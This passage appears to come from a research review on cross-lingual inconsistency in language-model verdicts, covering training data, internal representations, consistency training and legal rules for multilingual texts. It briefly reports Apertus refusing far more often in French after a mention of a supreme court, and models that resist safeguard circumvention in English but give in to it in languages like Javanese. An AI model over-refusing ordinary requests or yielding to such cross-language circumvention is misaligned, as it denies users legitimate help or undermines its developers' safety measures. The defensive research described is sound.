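The copies differed only in the extra documents, so the documents caused the differences in their answers. The effect was strongest in Chinese. It spread most to languages that share characters with Chinese, such as Japanese, but it also reached English. The size of the effect is a poor guide to commercial models, because the Chinese text came late in training, when new text tends to have more influence, and the copies had little other Chinese text to balance it.

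If state media has influenced commercial models in a similar way, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues had nine research assistants compare GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in both languages, after translating each pair of answers into a single language so that nobody could tell which was which. On average, 75.3% of the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable. For questions that were not about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. Using models as raters, the researchers found the same pattern in four commercial models, with figures from 69% for Claude Sonnet to 88% for Claude Opus. They also found it with questions from real users, and they replicated the main comparison with the newest models available when they published.

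These comparisons show that the language of the question changes the answer, but not that state media is the reason. Chinese and English text differ in many other ways. For example, ordinary Chinese writers may be more positive about China than English-speaking writers are.

The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. In countries with less press freedom, models' answers tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. In countries with the freest press, answers in the local language were about as favourable as those in English or slightly less so.

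This is only a correlation. The researchers also asked about the United States and China, which ruled out the possibility that models are simply more positive about everything in those languages. But some countries with little press freedom, such as Turkmenistan, also have languages with little text online, so the amount of text may contribute. Low press freedom and scarce text could also reinforce each other. Waight and colleagues expect powerful institutions to have the most influence in languages with little training data.

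The question about autocracy comes closest to applying a rule. If a website's policy were to label news from autocracies, the copy trained on scripted news would probably leave Chinese newspapers unlabelled. But the training may have changed only how the copy describes China, not its definition of "autocracy", in which case it would still use the word normally for every other country. Researchers could check by asking it about many countries, including invented ones.

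Text in one language can also change how a model represents words in another. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models on English alone or on English and one of eight other languages. They measured where 1,000 English concepts fell between pairs of opposites, such as whether "wedding dress" was closer to "red" or "white". Adding a language changed these positions more than retraining an English-only model from a different random starting point did.

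The result held when the models had the same amount of English training text and when they had the same amount of training overall, though no comparison could match both at once. Mukherjee and colleagues measured internal representations, so the changes they found may not affect answers. If they do, a model's English verdicts are not a neutral standard for judging its verdicts in other languages, because text in other languages has influenced the English verdicts too.

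Of the three causes, different content has the best support, because researchers have changed the content and seen the answers change.

### Preference and safety training

There is less evidence about later training in English. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, expected that training models to follow instructions would make their internal representations more English, because the data for it is often less multilingual than the text from the first stage of training. They compared models with and without this training and found little systematic shift toward English.

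The Llama 2 experiment also suggests that English training at the end does not necessarily remove what a model has learned from text in another language. Every copy had the same English instruction training, yet their Chinese answers differed.

However, teaching a model to follow instructions is different from teaching it which answers people prefer or which requests to refuse. Refusal training may have carried over unevenly in Apertus, which refused far more often in French than in German after a mention of a supreme court. The study that found this did not test that explanation by changing the model's training. Published figures on how much preference data exists in each language are also hard to find.

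Researchers could directly test how the language of preference training affects category boundaries by training two copies of a model on the same comparisons, one in English and one in Estonian, and then comparing how the copies classify sarcastic praise. Without such tests, researchers mostly have to infer the effect of English preference training.

### Looking inside a model

Researchers can also study how a model computes its answer. A model processes text in a series of layers, often 30 or more. Each layer computes a new set of numbers, called *activations*, from the previous layer's. The last layer's activations determine how likely each possible next word is.

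Researchers can decode a model's middle layer by applying the step that normally turns the last layer's activations into words. Schut and colleagues did this while Llama 3.1 wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake. The English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in the middle layers before the model wrote *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*, but no English equivalent appeared for grammatical words such as *du*. When models wrote in Mandarin, an English equivalent appeared for 71% of the words from Gemma 2, a mainly English model, and 41% of those from Aya, a model trained on 23 languages.

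Schut and colleagues also changed the activations. To make a model write about animals, for example, they added a pattern computed from sentences about animals. Patterns from English sentences generally worked better than patterns from the language the model was writing in. This is stronger evidence for English-centred concepts than decoding alone, because it shows that English-based patterns can affect what the model writes.

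How English a model seems still depends on the method used to measure it. Bayazit and colleagues compared decoding with a method that checks which language's typical activations a layer most resembles. For the same activations, basic decoding indicated more English, while the other method indicated more of the prompt's language. Decoding relies on a step meant for the last layer, so it may misrepresent the middle layers.

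Similarity to English does not necessarily indicate poor training in the other language. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that, in one reasoning model, languages with more training text had activations closer to those for English. Perhaps the model interpreted these languages more accurately and so extracted the same meaning from them as from English.

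### Swapping activations between languages

Another method is to copy activations from one prompt into another. Körner and colleagues had EuroLLM translate words such as the Estonian *seelik* (skirt) into other languages. Partway through, they replaced the word's activations with an average from prompts that translated a different word, such as "mill", between other languages. If the model produces the word for "mill" in the requested language, the average must represent the idea of a mill without being tied to one language. For most language pairs, the model translated "mill" at least as well this way as when asked to translate it directly.

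*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) also found evidence of shared concepts. It identified parts of several models that copy a word's meaning instead of its spelling. Disabling these parts in Llama 2 made translation worse, but the model could still copy nonsense.

Other results show that concepts are only partly shared. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (Mathewson, 2026) compared a Meta translation model's activations for 101 basic concepts in 135 languages. When the model read each word alone, the concept accounted for 45% of the variation and the language for 26%. The remaining 30% or so depends on the combination of concept and language, or is noise. A difference like the one between "blue" and *siniy* would be part of this remainder.

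In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that three models represented the differences between languages largely separately, but with more overlap among related languages. A developer who adjusts a model's behaviour in Spanish might therefore change its behaviour in Portuguese too.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used swapping to find out when language and content take effect. One of their three models was a 34-layer version of Gemma 3. They chose multiple-choice reading questions that it generally answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another, and copied activations from the successful prompt into the failing one. Copying them at layer 16 produced 22% correct answers, about chance for four options, while copying them at layer 17 produced 71%. Copying activations from a different question left accuracy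 near chance, so the original activations must have carried information about the answer.

In translation tests, activations copied from about layer 15 or 16 onward could switch the model's output to English, whichever sentence they came from. They usually couldn't switch it to another specific language until around layers 22 to 24, and that switch worked less often. The other two models showed the same order, with English first, then content, then the specific language. Qian and Scherrer changed only one position in the text at a time, so other parts of the model may have represented the language or the content earlier.

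### Shared concepts and different verdicts

A shared concept can make a model's answers agree across languages when they should differ. The Russian word *siniy* doesn't cover light blue, but a model whose middle layers represent *siniy* and "blue" as the same concept may put stickers on the light blue folders under both rules.

Körner and colleagues saw a similar loss of detail in words with several meanings. The French *avocat* can mean "lawyer" or "avocado". When the researchers inserted an average from other languages, EuroLLM's translation changed from "avocado" to "attorney". Its translation of the Spanish *mañana* changed from "morning" to "tomorrow". The average kept only the meaning that the other languages' words shared. The researchers did the averaging themselves, so the result doesn't show that models do it on their own. But if a model's shared concept of blue reflects many languages,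 it could lose the narrower range of *siniy* in a similar way.

Later layers could also make verdicts differ even when the middle layers agree. If the middle layers only slightly favour "no violation", a tendency to begin answers with "yes" in one language might reverse the verdict. Word choice matters even more when a model writes out its reasoning, because each word becomes part of the input for the next. If a late layer expresses the shared concept of blue as *siniy*, the rest of the reasoning may use the Russian word's narrower meaning, dark blue.

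None of these experiments examined verdicts under a written rule, so both possibilities are inferences. Researchers could test them by copying activations from the English version of the folder rule into the Russian version, one layer at a time. Suppose a model normally gives light blue folders a sticker only under the English rule. If copying a middle layer makes it give them a sticker under the Russian rule too, the model had already distinguished the two rules by that layer. If only copying a late layer has this effect, the difference probably arises as the model puts its verdict into words.

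## What makes a model more consistent, and what can be lost?

Developers can make a model's verdicts agree more often across languages even if nobody knows where inside the model they diverge. They can train the model to give matching answers or, without retraining it, change the rule, the case or the way the model reasons. Researchers designed most of these methods for questions that have the same right answer in every language. A rule and its translation may not share a right answer, so a method that works on exam questions can do harm when the rule contains a word like *siniy*.

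### Training a model to match its own answers

*Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) defines consistency by comparing a model's answers to a translated question with its answers to the original. For example, an English question is translated into Chinese, the model answers in Chinese, and the answer is translated back into English. The model is consistent if it favours the same answers, in roughly the same proportions, both ways.

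Their training objective rewards answers that the model would also give by the other route, and penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour. If translation is perfectly reversible, the best balance between the two has a simple form:

new English probability ∝ old English probability × (old Chinese probability)^β

The sign ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. The number β sets how strongly the Chinese answer influences the English one. The formula for Chinese swaps the two languages and has its own β.

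Suppose a model checking for insults gives a sarcastic comment a 70% chance of being a violation in English and a 20% chance in Chinese. With β at 1, "violation" gets 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and "no violation" gets 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Scaled to sum to 1, these give a 37% chance of a violation in both languages, so the English verdict changes to "no violation" because the model was more confident in Chinese.

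This can improve accuracy without an answer key. Liu and colleagues found that one model, Qwen2.5-14B, was much less confident in its answers when they were wrong. When its answers differ between languages, a right answer therefore tends to outweigh a wrong one.

Optimising this objective directly takes a lot of computation, because the model has to write new answers at every step. The researchers reduce the computation with direct consistency optimisation (DCO), which calculates the target from the original model's probabilities for a fixed list of answers. They tested it on nine open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their main consistency score, out of 100, compares how a model ranks the possible answers in two languages and gives most weight to the top of the ranking.

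The table shows one experiment, with general knowledge questions in 12 languages. It includes CALM, an earlier method that asks a model the same question in several languages and trains it to prefer the majority answer. The last four columns show changes in points.

| Model | Consistency before | DCO: consistency | DCO: accuracy outside English | CALM: consistency | CALM: accuracy outside English |
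|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.6 | +10.6 | +9.6 | +4.2 | +4.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 73.6 | +6.5 | +2.5 | +3.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.1 | +2.7 | +1.3 | +0.3 | −1.1 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 72.2 | +5.3 | +0.5 | +1.4 | −2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.9 | +9.4 | +7.6 | +3.0 | −5.0 |

CALM made all five models more consistent but made three of them less accurate in languages other than English. DCO did better on both consistency and accuracy, and its effect extended to subjects outside the training material. After training on 390 economics questions, Qwen2.5-14B became 10 to 11 points more consistent in anatomy, genetics and mathematics.

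In a smaller trial, the researchers optimised the original objective directly, in English and Chinese only, and let the models reason before answering. Of the questions that a model answered correctly in at least one language, the share it answered correctly in both rose from 68.9% to 72.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 70.9% to 71.8% for Gemma-3-12B.

The models also became more accurate, which tends to raise this share. If the correct answers in one language were unrelated to those in the other, the gains in accuracy alone would have added about 2.4 points for Qwen and 1.5 for Gemma. The trial, which the researchers call preliminary, is therefore weak evidence that the models became more consistent beyond getting more answers right.

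The choice of β matters most when a model knows one language far better than the other. Liu and colleagues trained a model on English and Yoruba with three settings:

| Setting | Consistency (45.7 before) | English accuracy | Yoruba accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pull | 57.2 | −15.9 | −1.2 |
| Yoruba pulls harder on English | 55.4 | −20.0 | −1.2 |
| English pulls harder on Yoruba | 51.7 | +3.0 | +1.4 |

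A developer who looked only at consistency would choose the first setting and lose almost 16 points of accuracy in English.

DCO suits differences that come from uneven training data, since it lets a model use in one language what it knows better in another. However, it cannot detect lexical differences. Suppose a developer includes the folder instruction and its Russian translation, with *siniy*, among the matching questions. A model that applies both correctly might give a light blue folder a 99% chance of a sticker in English and a 5% chance in Russian. With β at 1, the target becomes 84% in both languages, so training would replace a correct Russian answer with a wrong one. Liu and colleagues warn that enforcing consistency too strictly could erase legitimate differences between languages and cultures.

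A similar remedy has been tried for uneven safety training. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) deals with models that resist attempts to get round their safeguards in English but often give in to them in languages such as Javanese. It uses the model's own behaviour in the stronger language as the target for the weaker one, so developers need questions in each language but no example answers. The paper reports better safety even in languages left out of the training. But the method depends on the model behaving correctly in the stronger language. If a developer used Apertus's French behaviour as the target, for example, its frequent refusals after a mention of a supreme court could spread to other languages.

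### When the user has said who they are

Sometimes a user's identity determines which answer a model should give. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) describes a model that answers the same question about literature with "Shakespeare" in English and "Cervantes" in Spanish, even though it has the information that its user is British.

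The researchers treat the changed answer as a failure to follow instructions, because the instructions identify the user as British and a switch to Spanish doesn't change that. Without the stated identity, the Spanish answer might be a sensible guess about who is asking. The same reasoning applies to a rule that depends on local custom. If an employee has said that they work in Britain, an assistant should apply British customs whichever language the employee writes in.

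The researchers' method, C-3PO, trains a model on its own consensus:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question about everyday life in eight languages. The question names no country.
2. The answer given in the most languages becomes the consensus, provided that at least two languages share it and no other answer ties with it.
3. For each language, the researchers pair the consensus with an answer to reject. This is the model's own answer if it differed from the consensus, and otherwise usually a random alternative.
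4. They drop some questions so that the languages that disagree most often don't dominate the corrections.
5. Training makes the consensus answer more likely than the rejected one in every language.

The researchers seem to have used the stated identities only during testing, when they told each model that it was a person from one of eight countries. They measured consistency with a version of Fleiss' kappa that counts every unusable answer as a disagreement, so a model can't look consistent by failing to answer. They also measured how often the answer matched the stated country.

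| Model | Kappa before | Kappa after | Matched the country before | Matched the country after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.32 | 0.41 | 42.4% | 43.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42 | 0.47 | 49.9% | 43.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 58.4% | 55.9% |

All three models became more consistent, but only Qwen matched the stated country more often, and only slightly. If the original problem was a failure to follow instructions, C-3PO did not solve it. A model that gives a Mexican user the American answer in all eight languages is consistent, but its answer still doesn't match the user's country. If the training questions contained no identity for the model to follow, it is unsurprising that C-3PO did little to improve this.

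Llama also lost 7.8 points on a test of cultural knowledge about the eight countries. A softer version of the method recovered most of both losses. It gives more weight to languages where the model is confident and skips questions where the leading answers are close.

C-3PO addresses a training-data effect in which a model uses the language of a question as a clue to the user's culture. Resck and colleagues recommend consistency training only where a stated identity defines the expected culture, because adapting to the language is often appropriate when no identity is stated.

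### Disagreement as a reason to look again

*When Languages Disagree* describes a self-evolving judge that feeds disagreement between languages back into the prompt. The model's weights don't change, so this isn't training in the usual sense.

The judge translates a case into several languages, usually four, and gives a verdict and a reason in each. It then calculates the share of language pairs whose verdicts agree. If the share is below 0.8, the judge tries again, up to three times, with the earlier verdicts and reasons included in the prompt. With four languages, one differing verdict lowers the share to 0.5, so any disagreement triggers another round.

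The researchers compared this with a single judgment and with a majority vote across languages. Half of the answers to judge were correct, so guessing would score about 50%. These are the accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Dataset | Single judgment | Vote across languages | Self-evolving judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA (cause and effect) | 58.6% | 49.0% | 63.4% |
| Wino-X (what a pronoun refers to) | 67.0% | 50.4% | 72.9% |
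| XStoryCloze (story endings) | 74.5% | 75.3% | 78.8% |
| Belebele (reading) | 62.5% | 63.7% | 63.9% |
| MMLU-ProX (exam questions) | 56.2% | 57.1% | 60.3% |

On the first two datasets, the vote did no better than guessing. A majority vote can easily be less accurate than its best member. If a judge is right 90% of the time in English and 55% of the time in each of two other languages, and its mistakes are unrelated across languages, the majority is right only 75% of the time.

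That can't fully explain a score of 49%, though, and translation may have contributed. One Wino-X item says that a bag ripped when a boy put a toy in it "because it was too flimsy", and asks what was flimsy. To translate this into a language where "bag" and "toy" have different grammatical genders, the judge has to choose a pronoun that fits one of them. If it chooses wrongly, its translation contains the mistake before the judge reaches a verdict.

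The self-evolving judge was more accurate than a single judgment on every dataset. Its consistency, measured by kappa, rose too, for example from 0.22 to 0.39 on Wino-X. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, also improved on XCOPA, from 85.5% to 88.6%. The analysis suggests that disagreement leads the model to re-evaluate its answer, and that specific, correct reasons then help it choose the right verdict. Accuracy peaked at three rounds, but consistency kept rising with more rounds.

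The method can correct mistakes that come from weak knowledge of a language or from ordinary instability, because the reasons given in one language may reveal an error made in another. It takes several times as much computation as a single judgment. On a borderline case, it could also lead the judge to settle on one verdict when the other is equally justified.

### Changing the prompt

A company that uses someone else's model may be unable to train it, but it can rewrite the rule. If a word covers different things in different languages, the company can define it in the rule, as in "blue includes light blue". This works only if the model follows the definition.

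Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, tested whether models follow the definitions they are given. They gave four older models definitions of categories such as "hate speech" and "offensive", then swapped which definition went with which name. A model that relied entirely on the definitions should do very badly after a swap, because it would attach the wrong names. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, GPT-4's score for hate speech fell only from 0.42 to 0.27. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, it fell from 0.83 to 0.74. GPT-4 seems to have relied partly on the meanings it had already learned for the names.

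Swapping the definitions of two labels is a harsh test, because a sensible reader might suspect a mistake. The rule "Blue includes light blue" contradicts ordinary English less than attaching the definition of "offensive" to "normal" does. The rule contradicts ordinary Russian more than ordinary English if the translator uses *siniy*, which usually excludes light blue. A model might therefore follow the rule in English but not in Russian. The study did not compare languages, so this possibility needs its own test.

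Longer definitions can create new problems. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) found that definitions containing exceptions generally made models' answers to a repeated prompt less stable. In *Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society* (2026), models sorted Luxembourgish news comments using definitions written by two human annotators. Certain pronouns had helped the annotators recognize comments about identity, but the same clue led the models to overuse that category. Developers should therefore test a definition on real cases, even if people find it clear.

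Another option is to put the original word beside its translation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, did this with names in factual questions, for example by adding "France" in brackets after the Japanese name for the country. They tested 12 models on 2,619 facts in 17 languages. Of the facts that a model got right in at least one of two languages, the share it got right in both rose from 74% to 82% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 39% to 55% for OLMo-2-13B, which was trained mainly on English.

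This helps a model that fails to connect a foreign name with what it knows in English. France is the same country in every language, but "blue" includes light blue and *siniy* does not. Writing "*siniy* (blue)" in a Russian rule might therefore lead a model to put stickers on the light blue folders. That would help if the developer meant the English category, but it would be a mistake if they meant the Russian one. The experiment covered only facts, so the effect on rules remains to be tested.

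Examples can show where a boundary lies without relying on a definition. In the closest test, Resck and colleagues put two solved questions before each test question and showed each solved question in all eight languages with the same answer. Kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.35 for Qwen and from 0.41 to 0.44 for Llama, but fell slightly for Gemma, from 0.58 to 0.57. Those examples demonstrated consistency in general. A rule would probably benefit more from examples near its boundary, such as a light blue folder with the right verdict in each language, but none of these experiments tried that.

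If a model understands the language of the case poorly, the company can translate the case into English first. *Question Translation Training for Better Multilingual Reasoning* (2024) took a similar approach by training older models to translate maths questions into English. On one test, this raised accuracy in languages other than English from 35.4% to 47.6%. Answers also agreed more often across languages, especially for languages distant from English, such as Bengali and Swahili.

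Maths problems usually translate well. Other cases may lose a detail that the rule depends on, as when the Russian *golubaya papka* ("light blue folder") becomes just "a blue folder". An insult may also lose its force. Translating a case before applying the rule can therefore replace a misunderstanding with a translation error.

Finally, a developer can make the model always reason in the same language. This addresses differences that arise while the model writes out its reasoning, such as the shift in harshness that Li and colleagues found between English and Chinese. Verdicts can still change with the language of the case, which happened at least as often in their experiment.

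### What agreement can erase

Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, measured what is lost when a model's answers are made to agree across languages. They used questions that have the same answer everywhere, such as "What percentage of the body is water?", and questions whose answer depends on the country, such as "What is the emergency number?" They removed any mention of a country from the second kind, so the language of the question was the only clue to which country was meant.

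Researchers applied four methods to a version of Gemma 3 and tested it in six languages. The first method trained the model on translated instructions and answers. The second also made its internal representations of translated sentences more similar. The third used matching answers in English and other languages to train the model to prefer answers in the language of the question. The fourth involved no further training and shifted the model's activations towards English while it ran.

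Every method raised average accuracy on the universal questions, by 0.3 to 2.3 points, but lowered it on the local ones. The third method gained 1.9 points on universal questions and lost 3.4 on local ones. After training, the models also chose answers associated with Britain or the United States more often when the question was in another language.

Not every loss on the local questions would hurt a user. The test counted Spain's answer as correct in Spanish, so a model that stopped giving it might serve a Mexican user just as well. But the shift towards British and American answers suggests the models were often replacing one country's answer with another's, rather than taking more account of where the user lived.

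Some of the lost knowledge was still in the model. Han and colleagues computed the difference between activations for questions with and without a named country, and added it to the model's activations while it answered. This raised the local score of the model trained on translated instructions from 46.9% to 48.1%. The method worked best in later layers than those where the push towards English worked best, and combining the two improved both scores. Models that had gone through the more forceful training recovered less.

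These were questions about facts, and nobody seems to have run the same comparison on verdicts under a rule. A developer could do so by keeping two sets of cases out of training, one where speakers of both languages give the same verdict and one where they correctly give different verdicts, as with the light blue folders. Good training would make the model's verdicts agree more across languages on the first set and preserve the differences on the second.

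## Which language version of a specification should govern?

Before training or testing a model on cases where two versions of a rule disagree, a developer has to decide which verdict is right. If the English rule requires stickers on light blue folders and the Russian rule does not, the developer must choose one version or find a reading that fits both. Courts have long faced the same problem, because many treaties and all European Union laws exist in several languages but are supposed to have one meaning.

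### Treaties in several languages

Article 33 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers how to interpret treaties with official texts in more than one language. These texts have equal authority unless the treaty provides, or the parties agree, that one of them prevails when they differ. Any other translation has authority only if the treaty or the parties give it some.

An interpreter first presumes that each term means the same thing in every official text of a treaty. If comparing the texts reveals a difference in meaning, the interpreter tries to resolve it by the usual methods, such as considering the context, the treaty's purpose and the records of its negotiation. If the difference remains, the interpreter must adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts in light of the treaty's purpose.

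Two people can follow these steps and still disagree. Martino argues in *Determining Indeterminacy* that Article 33 offers only a "veneer of certainty". *Reconciling divergent meanings in the interpretation of multilingual treaties* describes a lack of practical guidance on when to compare the texts and how to reconcile them. According to a commentary on the UN Watercourses Convention's *Article 37*, courts and tribunals often just prefer the clearer text, or the one in the language they know best. The English and Russian texts of an investment treaty between Turkey and Turkmenistan seemed to differ on whether investors had to go to a local court first, and three tribunals reached three different conclusions.

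### A name on a butter coupon

In 1969 the European Commission allowed member states to sell surplus butter cheaply to people on certain welfare schemes. Buyers had to present a coupon, but the four language versions of the decision described it differently:

| Version | Wording | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| German | *auf ihren Namen ausgestellten Gutschein* | A coupon issued in the recipient's name |
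| Dutch | *op naam gestelde bon* | A coupon issued in the recipient's name |
| French | *bon individualisé* | A coupon that refers to the individual |
| Italian | *buono individualizzato* | A coupon that refers to the individual |

Germany issued coupons attached to a stub with the recipient's name and address. Erich Stauder, who qualified for them through a scheme for people disabled in the war, objected to showing his name to shopkeepers. A court in Stuttgart asked the European Court of Justice whether this requirement was compatible with the general principles of European law.

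In *Judgment of the Court of Justice, Stauder, Case 29/69* (1969), the court first had to work out what a decision required. Two of its four language versions called for a name and two did not, so counting versions could not settle the question. The court reasoned that a decision addressed to every member state must apply uniformly, and that interpreters therefore cannot read one version in isolation. They have to consider what the drafters intended and aimed to achieve, in the light of all four versions.

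The court did not accept that the decision was meant to impose stricter duties in some countries than in others, so it chose the most liberal reading that would still achieve the decision's aims. The coupon was meant to ensure that the butter reached the right people, and the Commission acknowledged that a number could serve this purpose. The drafting history also supported this reading. A committee had removed a reference to the buyer's identity from the draft, and the Commission explained that nobody had corrected the German and Dutch versions to match.

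The court concluded that the rule required a coupon to identify the recipient somehow, but neither required nor forbade using a name. The rule had the same meaning in all four languages, but each country could choose its own method of identification.

A developer could read a specification in much the same way, but should be careful about preferring the most liberal reading. That preference makes sense for a rule that burdens people who want cheap butter. For a rule against helping people build weapons, the reading that restricts the model least may defeat the rule's purpose. If so, it would fail the court's condition that a reading must still achieve the rule's aims.

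### People who trust their own version

The European Court of Justice returned to the subject in *Srl CILFIT v Ministero Della Sanita* (1982). An Italian court had asked whether the highest national courts must send every question about the meaning of European law to the European Court. The judges answered that a national court may decide a question itself if the answer is obvious and the court is convinced that it would be equally obvious to courts in other member states. They added that all language versions are equally authentic, so interpreting a provision involves comparing them.

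European Union law now has 24 language versions, and comparing them all in every case is unrealistic. Van der Jeught (2025) explains in *The Multilingualism Paradox in EU Law* that in 2021 the court relaxed the duty to compare them. National courts no longer have to examine every version, but they must take account of differences they know about.

This approach can be hard on people who have read only their own version. Dirk Endendijk, a Dutch farmer, tied up his calves with rope. The Dutch text of the directive referred to chains, while the English, French, German and Italian texts used more general words for a tether. In 2008 the court held that the rule covered any kind of tether, so Endendijk had committed an offence. The Dutch court that had referred the case then decided not to fine him. The mistake in the Dutch text was not corrected until 2015.

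Two Romanian companies did better, according to *The duty to compare language versions of EU law* (Van der Jeught, 2026). Each received about €1,945 in pandemic aid that was closed to most firms already in difficulty. The rules made an exception for small firms that had existed for less than three years, but the Romanian version mistakenly had "at least" instead of "less than". The companies were 13 and 18 years old, so they qualified only because of the mistake. After the Commission corrected the text, the Romanian authorities asked for the money back.

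In 2025 the European Court of Justice ruled that the correction applied from the beginning, but that the companies could keep the money. The Romanian text had been clear, so they had no reason to check the other language versions. Van der Jeught argues that people should never have to compare versions to find out what the law requires of them.

A developer can decide which version governs separately from how to treat someone who relied on another version. Suppose a company suspends a user for breaking the English version of its website's rules, although the user followed the published Spanish version. The company can decide that the English meaning applies from now on and still lift the suspension.

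### Three arrangements for a model

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models are both specifications for models that people use in many languages. Suppose such a specification contains the rule "Warn the user before giving advice that could cause harm", and the Spanish version translates "harm" as *daño*. Suppose also that *daño* covers damage to property, while "harm" in the English version covers only injury to people. If a user asks how to get a wine stain out of a sofa, and the best method might bleach the fabric, the Spanish version requires a warning but the English version does not.

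| Arrangement | Is a warning about the sofa required? |
|---|---|
| The English version governs | No, whatever language the user writes in |
| Both versions have equal authority | It depends on the purpose of the rule |
| The versions share a definition of "harm" | It depends on whether the definition includes damage to property |

### One authoritative language

The best argument for a single governing version is that everybody knows which text counts. The developer has one document to write and amend, and a translator's mistake cannot change the rule. Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a treaty to name one text that prevails when versions differ. Using one version may also reduce accuracy only slightly on simple tasks, since the judge model Jev did about as well with English instructions as with translated ones.

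The obvious objection is that many users cannot read the rule that applies to them. A Spanish speaker who reads the translation would expect a warning about the sofa and not get one. The developer can partly answer this by labelling translations as unofficial, noting where a word is known to differ, and not penalising anyone who reasonably relied on a translation.

Applying one language's word boundaries to everyone is harder to justify. The writers of the English rule may never have thought about sofas, so there may be no good reason for their word to settle the matter. Any other governing language would have the same drawback.

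Naming a governing version also does not ensure that the model applies it, since a model reasoning in Spanish may restate the English rule using the word *daño*. The developer would still need to test the model in Spanish.

### Several equal versions, read by their purpose

If all versions have equal authority, no group of users has to accept a second-class text. Differences between versions can also be useful because they reveal questions the writers left open, as van der Jeught points out about European law. The difference between "harm" and *daño* would prompt the developer to ask what the warning is for. The model should mention the bleaching of the sofa if the warning is meant to spare users losses they would regret, but it doesn't need to if the warning is only meant to protect people's health.

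This works only if the purpose is known, so a specification that relies on it should give reasons for its rules. Even then, readers cannot be sure their own version means what it appears to mean, as Endendijk discovered.

The more serious objection is that a model comparing the versions for itself would have to settle a disputed meaning again in each conversation, whereas the European Court of Justice can settle it once and national courts then have to follow its ruling. The model might reach different conclusions each time, and its conclusion might even depend on the language it reasons in, as verdicts on family disputes did in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

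The developer could answer this objection by acting as the court, deciding each known conflict once, publishing the decision and correcting the versions. The 2021 ruling suggests a manageable way to use these decisions. The model would need only a list of known differences and how the developer resolved them, so it would not have to compare every version of every rule.

### Shared definitions with local exceptions

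Under the third arrangement, every version uses the same definition, such as "harm includes serious damage to property". The rule then depends much less on whether "harm" and *daño* mean the same thing. Similarly, the CILFIT judgment notes that European law has its own terminology, and that a legal concept may mean something different there than in a country's national law.

The specification can also list exceptions for particular places. For example, it might require the model to explain tenants' rights according to the law where the tenant lives. If the model then gives tenants in Spain and Argentina different answers, anyone can check whether the specification requires the difference.

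Shared definitions cannot fully replace the other arrangements. Translators still have to translate the definitions, and the developer needs a way to decide between translations that differ. Models also do not always follow definitions closely. A developer could combine shared definitions with another arrangement by making one language version of the definitions authoritative.

The exceptions also raise a political objection. Someone has to decide which local norms deserve an exception, and people in the same country may disagree. A government might ask for an exception that stops a model from discussing official corruption, and call this a local norm. A developer can limit the problem by publishing a reason for each exception and specifying some rules that allow none. People can then criticize the developer's choices, but the developer still makes them.

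Definitions take work to write, translate and test, so it would make sense to start with the words that speakers or models are known to disagree about.

### The user's language and the user's country

An exception for Spain should not apply to everyone who writes in Spanish. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* that a question in Spanish might come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. These people share a language but have different health systems, clinical norms and laws.

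A developer can test whether a model confuses a user's language with their country by asking it about tenants' rights. If the developer writes in the prompt that the user is in Madrid, the model should apply Spanish law in every language. If the developer then changes only the city, to Buenos Aires, the model should apply Argentine law.

Users often don't mention their country. The language they write in is some evidence of where they are, but its strength varies. Icelandic points strongly to one country, while Spanish and English do not. If the question is about rent, the model can ask which country the user is in. If a delay could be dangerous, it can answer for the most likely country and name it, so that a user somewhere else will notice.

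### Should a medical question always get the same answer?

Bui and colleagues describe two groups of researchers who disagree about this. Most people who build multilingual medical tests translate the questions and keep the original answers. If a model's answer changes with the language, they count it as an error. This is reasonable for a question about how a drug works, because the drug works the same way whatever language the patient speaks, and a wrong answer could be dangerous.

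Other researchers argue that good answers can depend on the setting. In one study, a chatbot gave women in India information about sexual and reproductive health in local languages. The researchers scored its answers with HealthBench, OpenAI's medical grading criteria. Some answers lost marks because their dietary advice did not match a list of fish sold in the United States, and some breastfeeding advice failed because it left out American federal law.

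Guidelines can differ even between countries with similar medicine. To decide who needs osteoporosis treatment, American guidelines combine bone density with a risk calculator that uses about 10 variables, while the guidelines of German-speaking countries use a tool with more than 50.

Much of this disagreement goes away once the country is known. A woman in India should not get advice based on American law, even if she asks in English. Doctors treating a German speaker in Chicago will probably follow the American guidelines. In both cases the answer depends on the country and can be the same in every language.

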